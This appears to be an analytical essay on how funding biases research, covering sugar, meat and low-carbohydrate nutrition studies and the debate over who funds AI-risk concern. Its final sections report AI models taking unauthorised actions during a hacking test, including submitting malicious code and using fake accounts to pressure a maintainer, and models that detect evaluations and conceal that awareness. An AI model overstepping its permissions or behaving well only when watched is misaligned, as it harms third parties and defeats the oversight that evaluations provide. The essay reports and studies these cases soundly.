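Deep cuts now could provide that missing part of the test, but they could also make the results harder to interpret. The administration has already shut down the website that held the government's national climate assessments. If it also stops paying for measurements, researchers will publish fewer papers about damage from warming even if none of them has changed their mind. Counting papers would then be misleading, and it would be better to compare American estimates of a quantity such as climate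 sensitivity with estimates from countries that kept their budgets. If the American estimates drift lower than the others over the next decade, funding will be a plausible reason, although the gap alone won't show which estimates are right.

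## Nutrition research, where the tests disagree

Nutrition research has its own company archives, comparisons of studies by funder, and trials paid for by doubters, but these have settled much less than the equivalent work on smoking did.

### The sugar industry's review

In 1965 the Sugar Research Foundation, an American trade group, agreed to pay for a Harvard review that went on to blame heart disease on fat and not sugar. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the review in 1967 without mentioning the foundation. Cristin Kearns, Laura Schmidt and Stanton Glantz, the professor who had received the leaked tobacco files, uncovered the arrangement in *Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research* in 2016. The foundation had paid the equivalent of about $50,000, set the review's objective, supplied articles for it and seen drafts.

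Kearns's team accused the reviewers of a double standard, and MPR News' *50 years ago, sugar industry quietly paid scientists* (2016) gives examples. The reviewers rejected a study of rats on a low-fat, high-sugar diet because people rarely eat that way. They dismissed population studies that implicated sugar but accepted the same kind of study when it implicated fat.

*Was there ever really a "sugar conspiracy"?* (Johns and Oppenheimer, 2018) accepts that the sugar industry paid for the review but disputes what the payment caused. According to Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *Researchers Challenge Claims That Sugar Industry Shifted Blame to Fat*, the Harvard group had just finished a study funded by the dairy industry. Against the funder's interest, the study found that saturated fat from foods such as butter raised cholesterol, while sugar had little effect. The sugar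 industry heard about the study later and offered money for the review. On this account, it found scientists who already agreed with it, as the makers of the heart-rhythm drugs had.

Johns and Oppenheimer add that food companies paid researchers on both sides, and that journals did not then require authors to disclose funding. The American Heart Association had already advised people to limit saturated fat, so the review can't have caused that advice.

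*The sugar industry's influence on policy* (Kearns, Schmidt and Apollonio, 2018) answered that the Harvard scientists' earlier beliefs are irrelevant to whether their review was fair. That is true, but nobody has shown that the review would have been fairer without the sugar money. The scientists' beliefs may not have been independent of the industry, either. *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* reports that the industry had quietly funded one of the three reviewers, Fredrick Stare, since 1944, though the project the paper names was about tooth decay.

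There is better evidence of interference from the 1970s. Kearns and her colleagues found that the foundation had stopped funding a project and failed to disclose its early data when the results strengthened the case that sugar raises triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood.

Kearns's team also denied concluding that the 1967 review shaped science and policy. Johns and Oppenheimer pointed out that the team had told journalists the review delayed a consensus on sugar "for decades." *Re-evaluating Cardiovascular Risk*, a 2026 review, still makes the stronger claim, describing the money as a way to "manufacture scientific consensus," although it mentions the historians' objection.

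Slate Star Codex's *Some Context For That NYT Sugar Article* (2016) argued that exposing one industry's payment can mislead people when rival industries make similar ones. Meat and dairy producers, who wanted people to worry less about fat, also funded researchers. Later evidence also supports the case against saturated fat. A 2020 Cochrane review of long trials found that eating less of it reduced heart attacks, strokes and similar events by about 17% (95% confidence interval 2% to 30%), but had little effect on deaths.

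### Drinks, sweeteners and meat

Four teams have sorted nutrition studies by the studies' ties to industry. *Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles* (Lesser, Ebbeling and colleagues, 2007) covered 206 articles on soft drinks, juice and milk. *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Reporting Bias* (Bes-Rastrollo, Schulze and colleagues, 2013) covered 17 reviews of sugary drinks and weight gain, one of which reached two conclusions. *Industry study sponsorship and conflicts of interest* (López-Moreno, Fresán and Marchena-Giráldez, 2025) covered 44 trials of unprocessed red meat. *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?* (Teimouri, Sievert and colleagues, 2026) covered 500 studies of meat and health.

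| | Industry funding or ties | No known industry funding or ties |
|---|---|---|
| Drink trials unfavourable to the drink (Lesser and colleagues) | 0 of 16 | 7 of 19 |
| Conclusions that sugary drinks had no clear link to weight gain (Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues) | 5 of 6 | 2 of 12 |
| Trials unfavourable to red meat (López-Moreno and colleagues) | 0 of 29 | 11 of 15 |
| Studies favourable to meat (Teimouri and colleagues) | 54 of 78 | 28 of 323 |

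Chance is unlikely to explain any of these gaps. If the seven unfavourable drink trials had been distributed at random among all 35, the probability that none would be industry-funded is less than 1%. The sizes of the gaps are less certain. Across all types of drinks article, the odds of a favourable rather than unfavourable conclusion were 7.6 times as high with industry funding, but the 95% interval runs from 1.3 to 46.

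López-Moreno and colleagues report an "odds ratio" of 3.75 for favourable or neutral results, but the figure is a ratio of two percentages. All of the industry-linked trials had such results, compared with 26.7% of the others. Teimouri and colleagues estimated an odds ratio of 16.4 after adjusting for study design and quality. They did not adjust for the type of meat or the disease, so some of that gap may arise because industry research covers different questions.

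Some of the disagreement over sugary drinks was about how to describe similar numbers. One review without industry ties estimated that an extra daily serving raised children's body mass index by 0.06, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.10, and concluded that sugary drinks promote weight gain. A review funded by the American Beverage Association estimated 0.03, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.07, and called the association "near zero." The intervals overlap heavily, and for a child 1.4 metres tall, the estimates amount to about 120 and 60 grams of body weight.

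For artificial sweeteners, researchers can compare funders with opposite interests. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias*, by Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero, examined 31 reviews of sweetened drinks and weight. All four reviews funded by sweetener companies reached favourable conclusions, and all four funded by competing industries reached unfavourable ones. Of the other 23, 15 were favourable. But many reviews without industry funding had authors with industry ties. *Correction* (Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero, 2020) reports that 18 of the 22 reviews by authors with such ties were favourable, compared with one of the nine by authors without them. Sorting the reviews only by funder would have missed much of this difference.

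### Beef compared with what?

A diet trial measures the effect of red meat relative to whatever the comparison group eats. Suppose beef raises cholesterol by 6 units compared with beans and by 1 unit compared with chicken. Researchers can run both trials honestly, but a beef producer would rather pay for the one with chicken.

In a 2019 trial with 113 adults, Nathalie Bergeron and colleagues found that LDL cholesterol, the kind that contributes to heart disease, was about the same whether people ate red or white meat, and lower when they ate plant protein. López-Moreno and colleagues found that 16 of 23 trials comparing red meat with other animal protein had neutral results, but seven of ten comparing it with plant protein were unfavourable to red meat.

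Deirdre Tobias, a nutrition researcher at Harvard, examined which foods the industry-funded and independent trials had compared with red meat. Many industry-funded trials used chicken, fish or carbohydrates such as bagels and pasta, according to Oman Observer's *Is red meat bad for your heart?* (2025). Independent trials also used soy, nuts, beans and whole grains. Walter Willett, also at Harvard, said nobody could prove that the industry's scientists had left those foods out on purpose.

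The choice of animal or plant protein as the comparison doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. All 11 unfavourable trials were independent. If each trial had one comparison group, seven of the 11 used plant protein, and the other four were among the five to eight independent trials that didn't. At least 26 industry-linked trials also had no plant-protein comparison, and none of them was unfavourable. The rest of the gap could come from finer choices, such as leaner cuts of beef, or from how researchers described their results.

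There is some evidence that the measurements were sound. *Beef Consumption and Cardiovascular Disease Risk Factors*, a 2024 analysis that the beef industry also funded, combined the trials' measured results and found no difference by funder. It rated 71% of beef-funded trials as having a low risk of bias, compared with 40% of the others. So the industry probably influenced the literature mainly by choosing what to compare, which a check of each trial's quality would not reveal.

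### Trials paid for by doubters

In 2012 the journalist Gary Taubes and the physician Peter Attia founded the Nutrition Science Initiative, a charity that raised money to test unorthodox ideas about obesity. They favoured the carbohydrate-insulin model, which holds that carbohydrates raise the hormone insulin and that insulin traps fat in fat cells. The rest of the body then runs short of fuel, so it burns less energy and the person gets hungrier. If the model is right, people who replace carbohydrate with fat should burn more energy even if they eat the same number of calories.

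The charity funded a trial by a team that included Kevin Hall, a sceptic at the NIH. *Mystery or method?* (Hall, 2019) describes the trial, in which 17 overweight or obese men lived on a metabolic ward where staff controlled their food. The men ate a high-carbohydrate, high-sugar diet for four weeks, then a ketogenic diet, which has very little carbohydrate, for another four, with calories and protein kept the same.

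The team published its results in 2016. In sealed chambers that measured the men's breathing, energy use rose by only 57 calories a day on the ketogenic diet, and the men lost fat more slowly than before. The team also estimated energy use by having the men drink water containing rare isotopes and measuring how quickly the isotopes left their bodies. This method gave an increase of 151 calories a day.

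*Energy expenditure and body composition changes after an isocaloric ketogenic diet* (Friedman and Appel, 2019) reanalysed the public data to test whether confinement in the chambers had hidden a larger effect. Mark Friedman worked for the Nutrition Science Initiative. Hall thought errors in the isotope method were a more likely explanation. An extra 151 calories a day for four weeks would use up about 4,200 calories, or nearly half a kilogram of body fat, which is hard to reconcile with slower fat loss. But all the men ate the diets in the same order and were losing weight throughout, so any change that came with time could look like an effect of the second diet.

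Researchers at Boston Children's Hospital got results that fit the theory better. *Ketogenic Diet and Weight Loss* describes their earlier trial of 21 people, who burned about 300 calories a day more on a very low-carbohydrate diet than on a low-fat one. The very low-carbohydrate diet also had more protein (30% of calories against 20%), which also raises energy use. In 2018 the same group published a trial of 164 adults, partly funded by the Nutrition Science Initiative. They kept protein equal and found a difference of about 200 calories a day. Hall disputed that result too, because the difference was smaller under the analysis the researchers had originally planned.

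The largest trial the charity helped fund was DIETFITS, at Stanford, in which 609 overweight adults followed a healthy low-fat or a healthy low-carbohydrate diet for a year. The low-fat group lost an average of 5.3 kg and the low-carbohydrate group lost 6.0 kg. *Beyond Calories* gives the difference as 0.7 kg, with an interval from −0.2 to 1.6 kg, so any average advantage for the low-carbohydrate diet was probably small. The low-fat diet did more to reduce LDL cholesterol, and the low-carbohydrate diet did more to reduce triglycerides. Neither the genes the researchers tested nor people's insulin secretion predicted which diet would work better for them.

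Supporters of low-carbohydrate diets can reply that DIETFITS never compared such a diet with a typical high-sugar one. According to *Should carbohydrate-modified diets be the first option for weight loss*, both groups cut down on foods that raise blood sugar. When researchers combined the groups, measures such as added sugar predicted weight loss, while the change in total fat did not. This is only suggestive, because people chose how strictly to follow their diets, and those who gave up sugar may have made other changes too. In *Weight, insulin resistance, blood lipids, and diet quality changes*, Aronica, Landry and colleagues (2023) looked at the people who reported the most extreme versions of each diet and still found no significant difference in weight loss.

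The Boston trial that the charity helped fund partly supported the theory, so citing only the two disappointing ones would be misleading.

### Why diet is harder to study than smoking

Smokers died of lung cancer at about ten times the rate of non-smokers, while studies of single foods usually find relative risks below 1.5. Ordinary confounding can produce a ratio that small. Suppose red meat is harmless, but lack of exercise doubles the risk of heart disease. If half of heavy meat eaters don't exercise, compared with a quarter of other people, the relative risk for heavy meat eaters will be

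$$\frac{1 + 0.5}{1 + 0.25} = 1.2.$$

Fisher's gene had to be more than nine times as common among smokers to explain a ninefold risk, but a habit only twice as common is enough to explain the smaller risks found in nutrition studies. EBSCO, a publisher of medical reference works, warns of "healthy user" bias, which arises because people who follow advice to avoid red meat often follow other health advice. Researchers also disagree on how to summarise these studies. *Intake of Unprocessed and Processed Meat and the Association with Cardiovascular Disease* lists two reviews from 2019, one that found a link with heart disease and one that found none, and rates confidence in both as critically low.

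Most large studies also depend on people's memory of what they ate. If the errors are random and the logarithm of the risk rises steadily with intake, researchers will observe

$$RR_{\text{observed}} = RR_{\text{true}}^{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of the variation in reported diets that is real. If $\lambda$ is 0.4, a true relative risk of 1.5 shrinks to about 1.18, which is easy to mistake for confounding. A true risk of 10 shrinks to 2.5, which is still hard to miss. Errors in diet reports aren't always random, since people may leave out foods they feel guilty about, and this can bias results in either direction.

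Randomised trials avoid much of the confounding, but few people will eat an assigned diet for twenty years. The red-meat trials lasted only weeks or months and measured things like cholesterol and blood pressure, not heart attacks. If a diet raised the share of people who had a heart attack from 5% to 5.5%, a trial would need about 31,000 people on each diet to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the share rose from 0.5% to 5%, about 200 on each diet would be enough. Money for such large trials is scarce, and less than 5% of the NIH's budget went to nutrition research in 2023.

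Researchers also have stakes of their own. Lesser and colleagues argued that personal biases tend to cancel out, because one scientist can build a career on a theory and another by debunking it, while a company's money always pushes in the same direction. But personal biases can cancel out only if a field has enough people on each side. Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues acknowledged that academics without industry funding can also be prejudiced, and John Ioannidis and John Trepanowski proposed in 2018 that nutrition researchers disclose their own diets when these are relevant to their work.

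Cara Ebbeling and David Ludwig classified the conclusions in the drinks comparison without knowing who the funders were. They also worked on the Boston low-carbohydrate trials, and Ludwig has written a popular diet book based on the theory those trials tested. But Christopher Gardner, who led DIETFITS, was a longtime vegetarian when he published a 2007 trial in which women on the meat-heavy Atkins diet lost the most weight.

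### Who advised on the current US guidelines

The US government issued new dietary guidelines in January 2026, under Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Nestle (2026), in *PCRM sues government to cancel the 2025-2030 Dietary Guidelines*, praises the guidelines' advice to eat real food and limit ultra-processed products but calls the advice to double protein unsubstantiated. Nestle, a nutrition scholar who has long criticised food companies, also finds it inconsistent to recommend more sources of saturated fat while keeping the limit on that fat at 10% of calories. That limit is about 22 grams on 2,000 calories a day, and three cups of whole milk and a tablespoon of butter contain about 20.

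On August 19, the Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine asked a federal court to have the guidelines withdrawn. Its *Physicians Sue Government to Withdraw Dietary Guidelines for Americans* (2026) alleges that a "Secret Panel" of food-industry insiders illegally influenced the guidelines. The committee also argues that officials chose the reviewers without public oversight, according to Law360's *HHS, USDA Must Withdraw Dietary Guidelines, DC Court Told*. The committee promotes plant-based diets, so it would probably have disliked this advice regardless of who wrote it.

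Industry ties alone can't explain why the advice changed, because the earlier committee had them too. In 2022 Mélissa Mialon and colleagues reported that 19 of the 20 experts on the committee for the 2020–2025 guidelines had ties to food or drug companies. To show that the new reviewers' ties mattered, the plaintiffs would need evidence such as drafts in which the advice on meat or dairy changed after those reviewers became involved. Such evidence still wouldn't show whether the new advice is wrong, because judging that depends on the same small effects and short trials.

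## The funding argument about AI risk

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Critics of the concern about this risk make two opposite arguments about money. Some say that wealthy donors paid for the concern, and others say that AI companies promote it because it is good for business.

Most of the donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed these donors for Americans' distrust of the technology. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that Sacks described a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Sacks also cited a survey in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States,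 thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

The survey doesn't support him very well. The figure was 40% in Canada and 36% in the Netherlands, so Americans are not unusually gloomy for a rich Western country. Their main worries also differ from the donors'. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). People can rank a danger last and still take it seriously, and 63% of Americans said in a 2026 *Politico* poll that AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. But if donors had manufactured the distrust, their own issue would probably rank higher.

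Trump administration officials also criticized effective altruism in September 2026. The Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called the movement's ideology "dangerous". Forlini notes in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026) that the administration wanted to avoid regulation because it feared losing ground to China and hurting the stock market. The officials attacked the movement's beliefs but offered little evidence about what the donors' money had changed. A month later, the administration's AI task force commissioned a report on AI risks, including the risk of losing control of models, and asked Michael to set up a system for reporting incidents.

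### What the $2.9 billion includes

Sacks took his figure from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who maps the organisations working on existential risk and considers them a top-down rather than a grassroots movement. In 2025 she put the donors' spending at more than $1 billion, and by October 2026 her total was $2.879 billion. She attributed about 71% of that, or roughly $2 billion, to Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation that gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

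Like the $79 billion that critics quote for climate, this total combines different things: past grants, transfers between organisations and projections. The largest projection is Coefficient Giving's. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the foundation reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (recruiting and training people) of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and says it is on track for over $1 billion in 2026. So about a third of Weiss-Blatt's total was one funder's forecast for a year that hadn't ended. The forecast was plausible, since the foundation had committed $352 million in August alone.

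Adding up grants can easily overstate the funding for AI safety, because several organisations in the field both receive grants and make them. If a foundation gives $10 million to a charity that passes $8 million on to researchers, someone who adds up both sets of grants will count $18 million, though the foundation gave only $10 million.

The dates of the funding matter more than the exact sum. Coefficient Giving's figures for 2024 to 2026 come to about $1.5 billion, more than half of the $2.879 billion total. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the whole world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020. Most of the $2.879 billion came too late to have influenced the hundreds of researchers and executives who signed a statement in May 2023 saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The recent money will probably affect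 the field most in the 2030s, once the people it trains have established careers.

Much of the money also pays for research, not publicity. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Some donors do pay to influence what the public hears. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reports that a nonprofit close to the AI safety movement is funding coverage of AI. One could test Sacks's claim about propaganda by adding up such grants and finding out how much control the funders had over the stories.

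### The charge against the companies

Tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that AI executives instead draw attention to speculative future harm. In his view, this makes present problems such as discrimination and deepfakes seem small and suggests that only the companies can control what they have built. He wrote the piece for AlgorithmWatch, a German organisation that monitors automated decision-making.

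His evidence is mostly about timing. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and others called for a pause in training the most powerful models. None of the executives who signed the call paused their own training afterward. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the May statement about extinction and praised the voluntary rules that companies had designed in the United States. She later pushed to weaken much of the Act.

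That is suggestive, but the timeline has problems. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic didn't sign the March letter, so they broke no promise by continuing their work. Kayser-Bril writes that government documents from before 2023, including American ones from 2016, never listed societal collapse among the risks of AI. But a White House report of October 2016 mentioned the possibility that superintelligent machines could drive humans extinct, though it concluded that such long-term worries should have little effect on current policy. And Sam Altman wrote in early 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. That was months before he co-founded OpenAI, when he had no AI regulation to deflect.

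There is better evidence that companies warn about future risks while resisting regulation now. In 2022 OpenAI privately told European officials that its general-purpose systems should not automatically count as high-risk under the AI Act, according to documents that *Time* obtained. Companies usually lobby for lighter rules, so this doesn't show that OpenAI's leaders disbelieved their own warnings.

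Other critics describe different ways that AI companies benefit from warnings of extinction. Ahmed (2026) argues in *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid* that the largest firms use unproven warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals. Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of apocalypse makes people overlook data centres and military AI. This resembles what O'Connor and Freeborn call industrial distraction, which works just as well when the distracting claim is true.

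Investors may reward alarm too. *The 'AI Fear Arbitrage', and Who Profits from the Panic* (Parekh, 2026) describes a Monday when rumours spread that unreleased AI research had broken a widely used form of encryption. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for more regulation of advanced AI that morning, and the company's shares jumped. One jump is very weak evidence of a strategy, since investors might have been impressed by the research.

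### Who worried first, and who pays for the other side

Concern about AI risk predates this funding. In 1951 the computing pioneer Alan Turing said people should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good predicted that an "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention humanity needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. In their history of philanthropy in this area, Campos and Schiff date its beginnings to the early 2000s. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said the foundation became interested about ten years earlier, when people found the subject weird (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

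So neither the donors nor today's AI companies invented the argument, just as the theory of global warming didn't come from federal budgets. But the donors and companies could still have made the argument far more popular than its merits justify. Good's paper had been in print for decades before more than a handful of people worked on the problem.

Opponents of AI regulation are also well funded. Leading the Future, a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By October 2026 it was struggling. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the committee had received no new donations in the previous quarter, while committees favouring AI safety had become a major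 source of campaign money. A reply to Sacks that the industry outspends the safety movement in politics would therefore need support from the latest filings.

Some industry leaders dismiss the risk outright. Yann LeCun, who was chief AI scientist at Meta until 2025, has called the idea that AI threatens humanity's survival nonsense. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that fears of AI killing everyone rest on a category error. If extinction talk benefited the whole industry, they would have no commercial reason to reject it. Their dismissals therefore count against Kayser-Bril's claim about the industry as a whole. They count less against Ahmed's claim, which covers only the leading labs, because an investor in many small AI companies would lose from rules that favour those labs.

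### What the donors would like to be true

It is much harder to say what AI safety donors want than what tobacco companies wanted, because much of the donors' money comes from shares in AI companies, or soon will.

Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. A spokesperson said he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). When Anthropic went public in November 2026, investors valued it at $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the Anthropic and OpenAI listings could together create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If donors spent a tenth of that each year, it would come to $37 billion.

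Only some of this will go to AI safety. Coefficient Giving, for example, has promised $4.5 billion to global health programmes from 2026 to 2028 (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*). But the founders have pledged shares worth so much that a 1% fall in their value would cost future recipients $1.12 billion, about as much as Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in all of 2026.

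Public concern about AI could raise or lower those share prices. Strict limits on training new models would probably lower them, while rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow might raise them. Without knowing which effect is larger, readers can't tell whether an alarming study by one of these donors' grantees serves its funder's financial interest or goes against it.

Donors who hold AI shares have a fairly clear interest in people believing that AI is extremely powerful, dangerous enough to need responsible companies, and manageable enough to keep building. They would have reason to dislike a study showing that AI is overhyped, or one showing that nobody can build it safely. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, accuses the movement of being too close to the companies, nearly the reverse of Sacks's complaint. Berger rejects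 the suggestion that his foundation is the "Anthropic Foundation" and says it doesn't have the same personal stakes in the companies' rivalry.

The shares also affect who can check the companies' work. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, and OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to help analyse the incident. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving the previous November. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and another major donor, are already heavily exposed to AI. If so, a crash in AI shares would shrink the budgets of the people examining the companies as well as the companies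 themselves.

### Falsification, selection and silence in AI research

There is no good evidence of falsification on either side. Sacks's word "propaganda" implies that people are knowingly spreading falsehoods, but he supported it with only a dollar total and a survey. Nobody has identified a faked experiment, or a memo in which a donor or researcher admits that the danger is invented. Kayser-Bril has no such memo from the companies either, and he concedes that executives are less likely to have secretly agreed on a convenient story than to have each decided to use it. Judge Kessler could rule against the tobacco companies because she had their files.

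The evidence for selection is stronger, though it mostly shows that donors have the means to select. Berger said that safety infrastructure like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support." At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the employee who investigated it. The foundation approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a pipeline of talent into AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Newcomers like these did much to shift the field in Holman and Bruner's simulation. Campos and Schiff also list a lack of feedback among the problems of this kind of philanthropy, and without it a funder may keep backing a mistaken approach for years.

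As with climate, a critic who says that selection changed the conclusions has to name a neglected method that gives more reassuring answers. Weiss-Blatt's total is not evidence of such a method, whatever its size. The critic must also account for selection by the companies, which hire far more AI researchers than the charities do and are unlikely to attract people who think the work should stop.

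There is testimony that fear of losing funding discourages criticism. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) say that their paper criticising the methods of existential-risk research went through 28 versions and about 20 reviewers, and that they lost friends and collaborators over it. Some people, often senior scholars, tried to stop them from publishing, largely for fear of offending funders. These scholars said privately that researchers who criticised the movement's central figures could lose funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Others thanked Cremer and Kemp for saying what they would not dare to write themselves.

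Cremer and Kemp added, "We don't know if these concerns are warranted." In the comments, an employee of Open Philanthropy replied that whoever had predicted the funder would be angry didn't speak for it. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, offered to help fund critical work, and so did the head of EA Funds, another grant-maker. One commenter thought the hostile reactions came mainly from weaknesses in the paper's arguments.

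The replies are reassuring about what those funders intended, but fear of a threat can keep people quiet even if the threat isn't real. The success rate of critics' later applications would be better evidence, as it would be for climate grants. The paper objected to how a few influential thinkers defined and studied existential risk, and suggested that their approach might even make catastrophe more likely. It didn't argue that AI is safe, so it is decent evidence that researchers were afraid to challenge the dominant approach, but weaker evidence that the field was hiding doubts about the danger.

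Company money has also discouraged people from speaking. Until journalists exposed the practice in May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Some employees' shares were worth millions of dollars, so anyone who left with worries about safety had a strong reason to keep quiet.

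## Which tests can be applied to claims about AI risk

The motives of donors and companies can't show whether AI is dangerous, so the claims themselves need testing. Some claims describe what current models can do, such as break into a computer network, and other researchers can check these by repeating the experiments. Others predict what models will do by a stated date, and anyone can check them once the date has passed. Estimates of the probability of catastrophe are harder to test because no experiment measures that probability directly.

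Both sides tend to conflate claims about what AI models can do with claims about extinction. Evidence that a model can hack a company does not show that it will kill everyone, and doubting extinction is not a reason to doubt that the model can hack.

### Outside tests of what models can do

OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if the model can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. It gave its model GPT-6.2 Astra that rating in November 2026. A frightening rating is also good publicity for a powerful product, so a critic will want to know whether an outsider gets the same result.

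The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that earlier AISI networks contained a weak path for models to find, but this one had none.

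| OpenAI model | Completed runs in which it took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's rating. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, which would still be alarming. But all the runs were on one network, with nobody defending it, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) adds that the models' cyber safeguards were off, so the results don't show what the public can do with the models. The test mostly supports the second half of OpenAI's definition, about new attacks on hardened targets, and is weaker evidence about "many" real-world systems.

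Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, used different challenges that included real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 39% success rate for GPT-6 Astra on the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two outside testers therefore agree that hacking ability rose sharply, though neither model solved any of Irregular's challenges in the top category, "Elite."

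AISI wrote its own test and doesn't sell AI models, but it isn't fully independent. It could not have run the test unless OpenAI had given it a pre-release model with the safeguards off, and an institute that exists to study AI's dangers has some interest in finding them. AISI also publishes reassuring results, which makes its reports of danger more believable. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed case.

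### When the model recognises the test

Good behaviour is harder to test than hacking ability. A model can't break into a network by accident, but it may behave well only because it has detected that it is being observed.

Anthropic and AISI both report that Claude Mythos 5.2, a model Anthropic released in November 2026, often recognises tests. Anthropic's researchers looked at the model's internal activity during automated audits and scored how far awareness of a test had influenced its choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this awareness had shaped a real choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The two percentages measure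 different things, since a model can consider a possibility without acting on it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

A model's output also doesn't always show that it has recognized an evaluation. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in AISI's tests, an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

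Suppose a model misbehaves in half of the situations it believes are real but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96 out of 100 scenarios, only the other four can reveal this, and it has a 6% chance ($0.5^4$) of passing all four. A hundred clean results would then provide about as much evidence of good behavior as four results from a model that never suspected a test. In the post, cheema complains, fairly, that Anthropic reports how often test awareness influences the model but gives little indication of how much better or worse the model behaves as a result.

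In one case, a company and a government separately analysed the same bad behaviour by an AI model. During an AISI hacking test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had internet access and was supposed to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI (2026) reported that in the most serious run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

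Both analyses found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models tested. They disagreed about why newer models behaved better, which could be due to improved training or to the models' awareness of being evaluated (XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) compares the two). As in the bisphenol A programme, where scientists studied the same rats and drew different conclusions, access to the same data resolved what had happened but left its interpretation in dispute.

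### Does AI speed up AI research?

Many people who fear a catastrophe expect AI to take over the work of improving AI, making progress too fast for anyone to supervise. Three groups looked for signs of this in autumn 2026 and got different answers.

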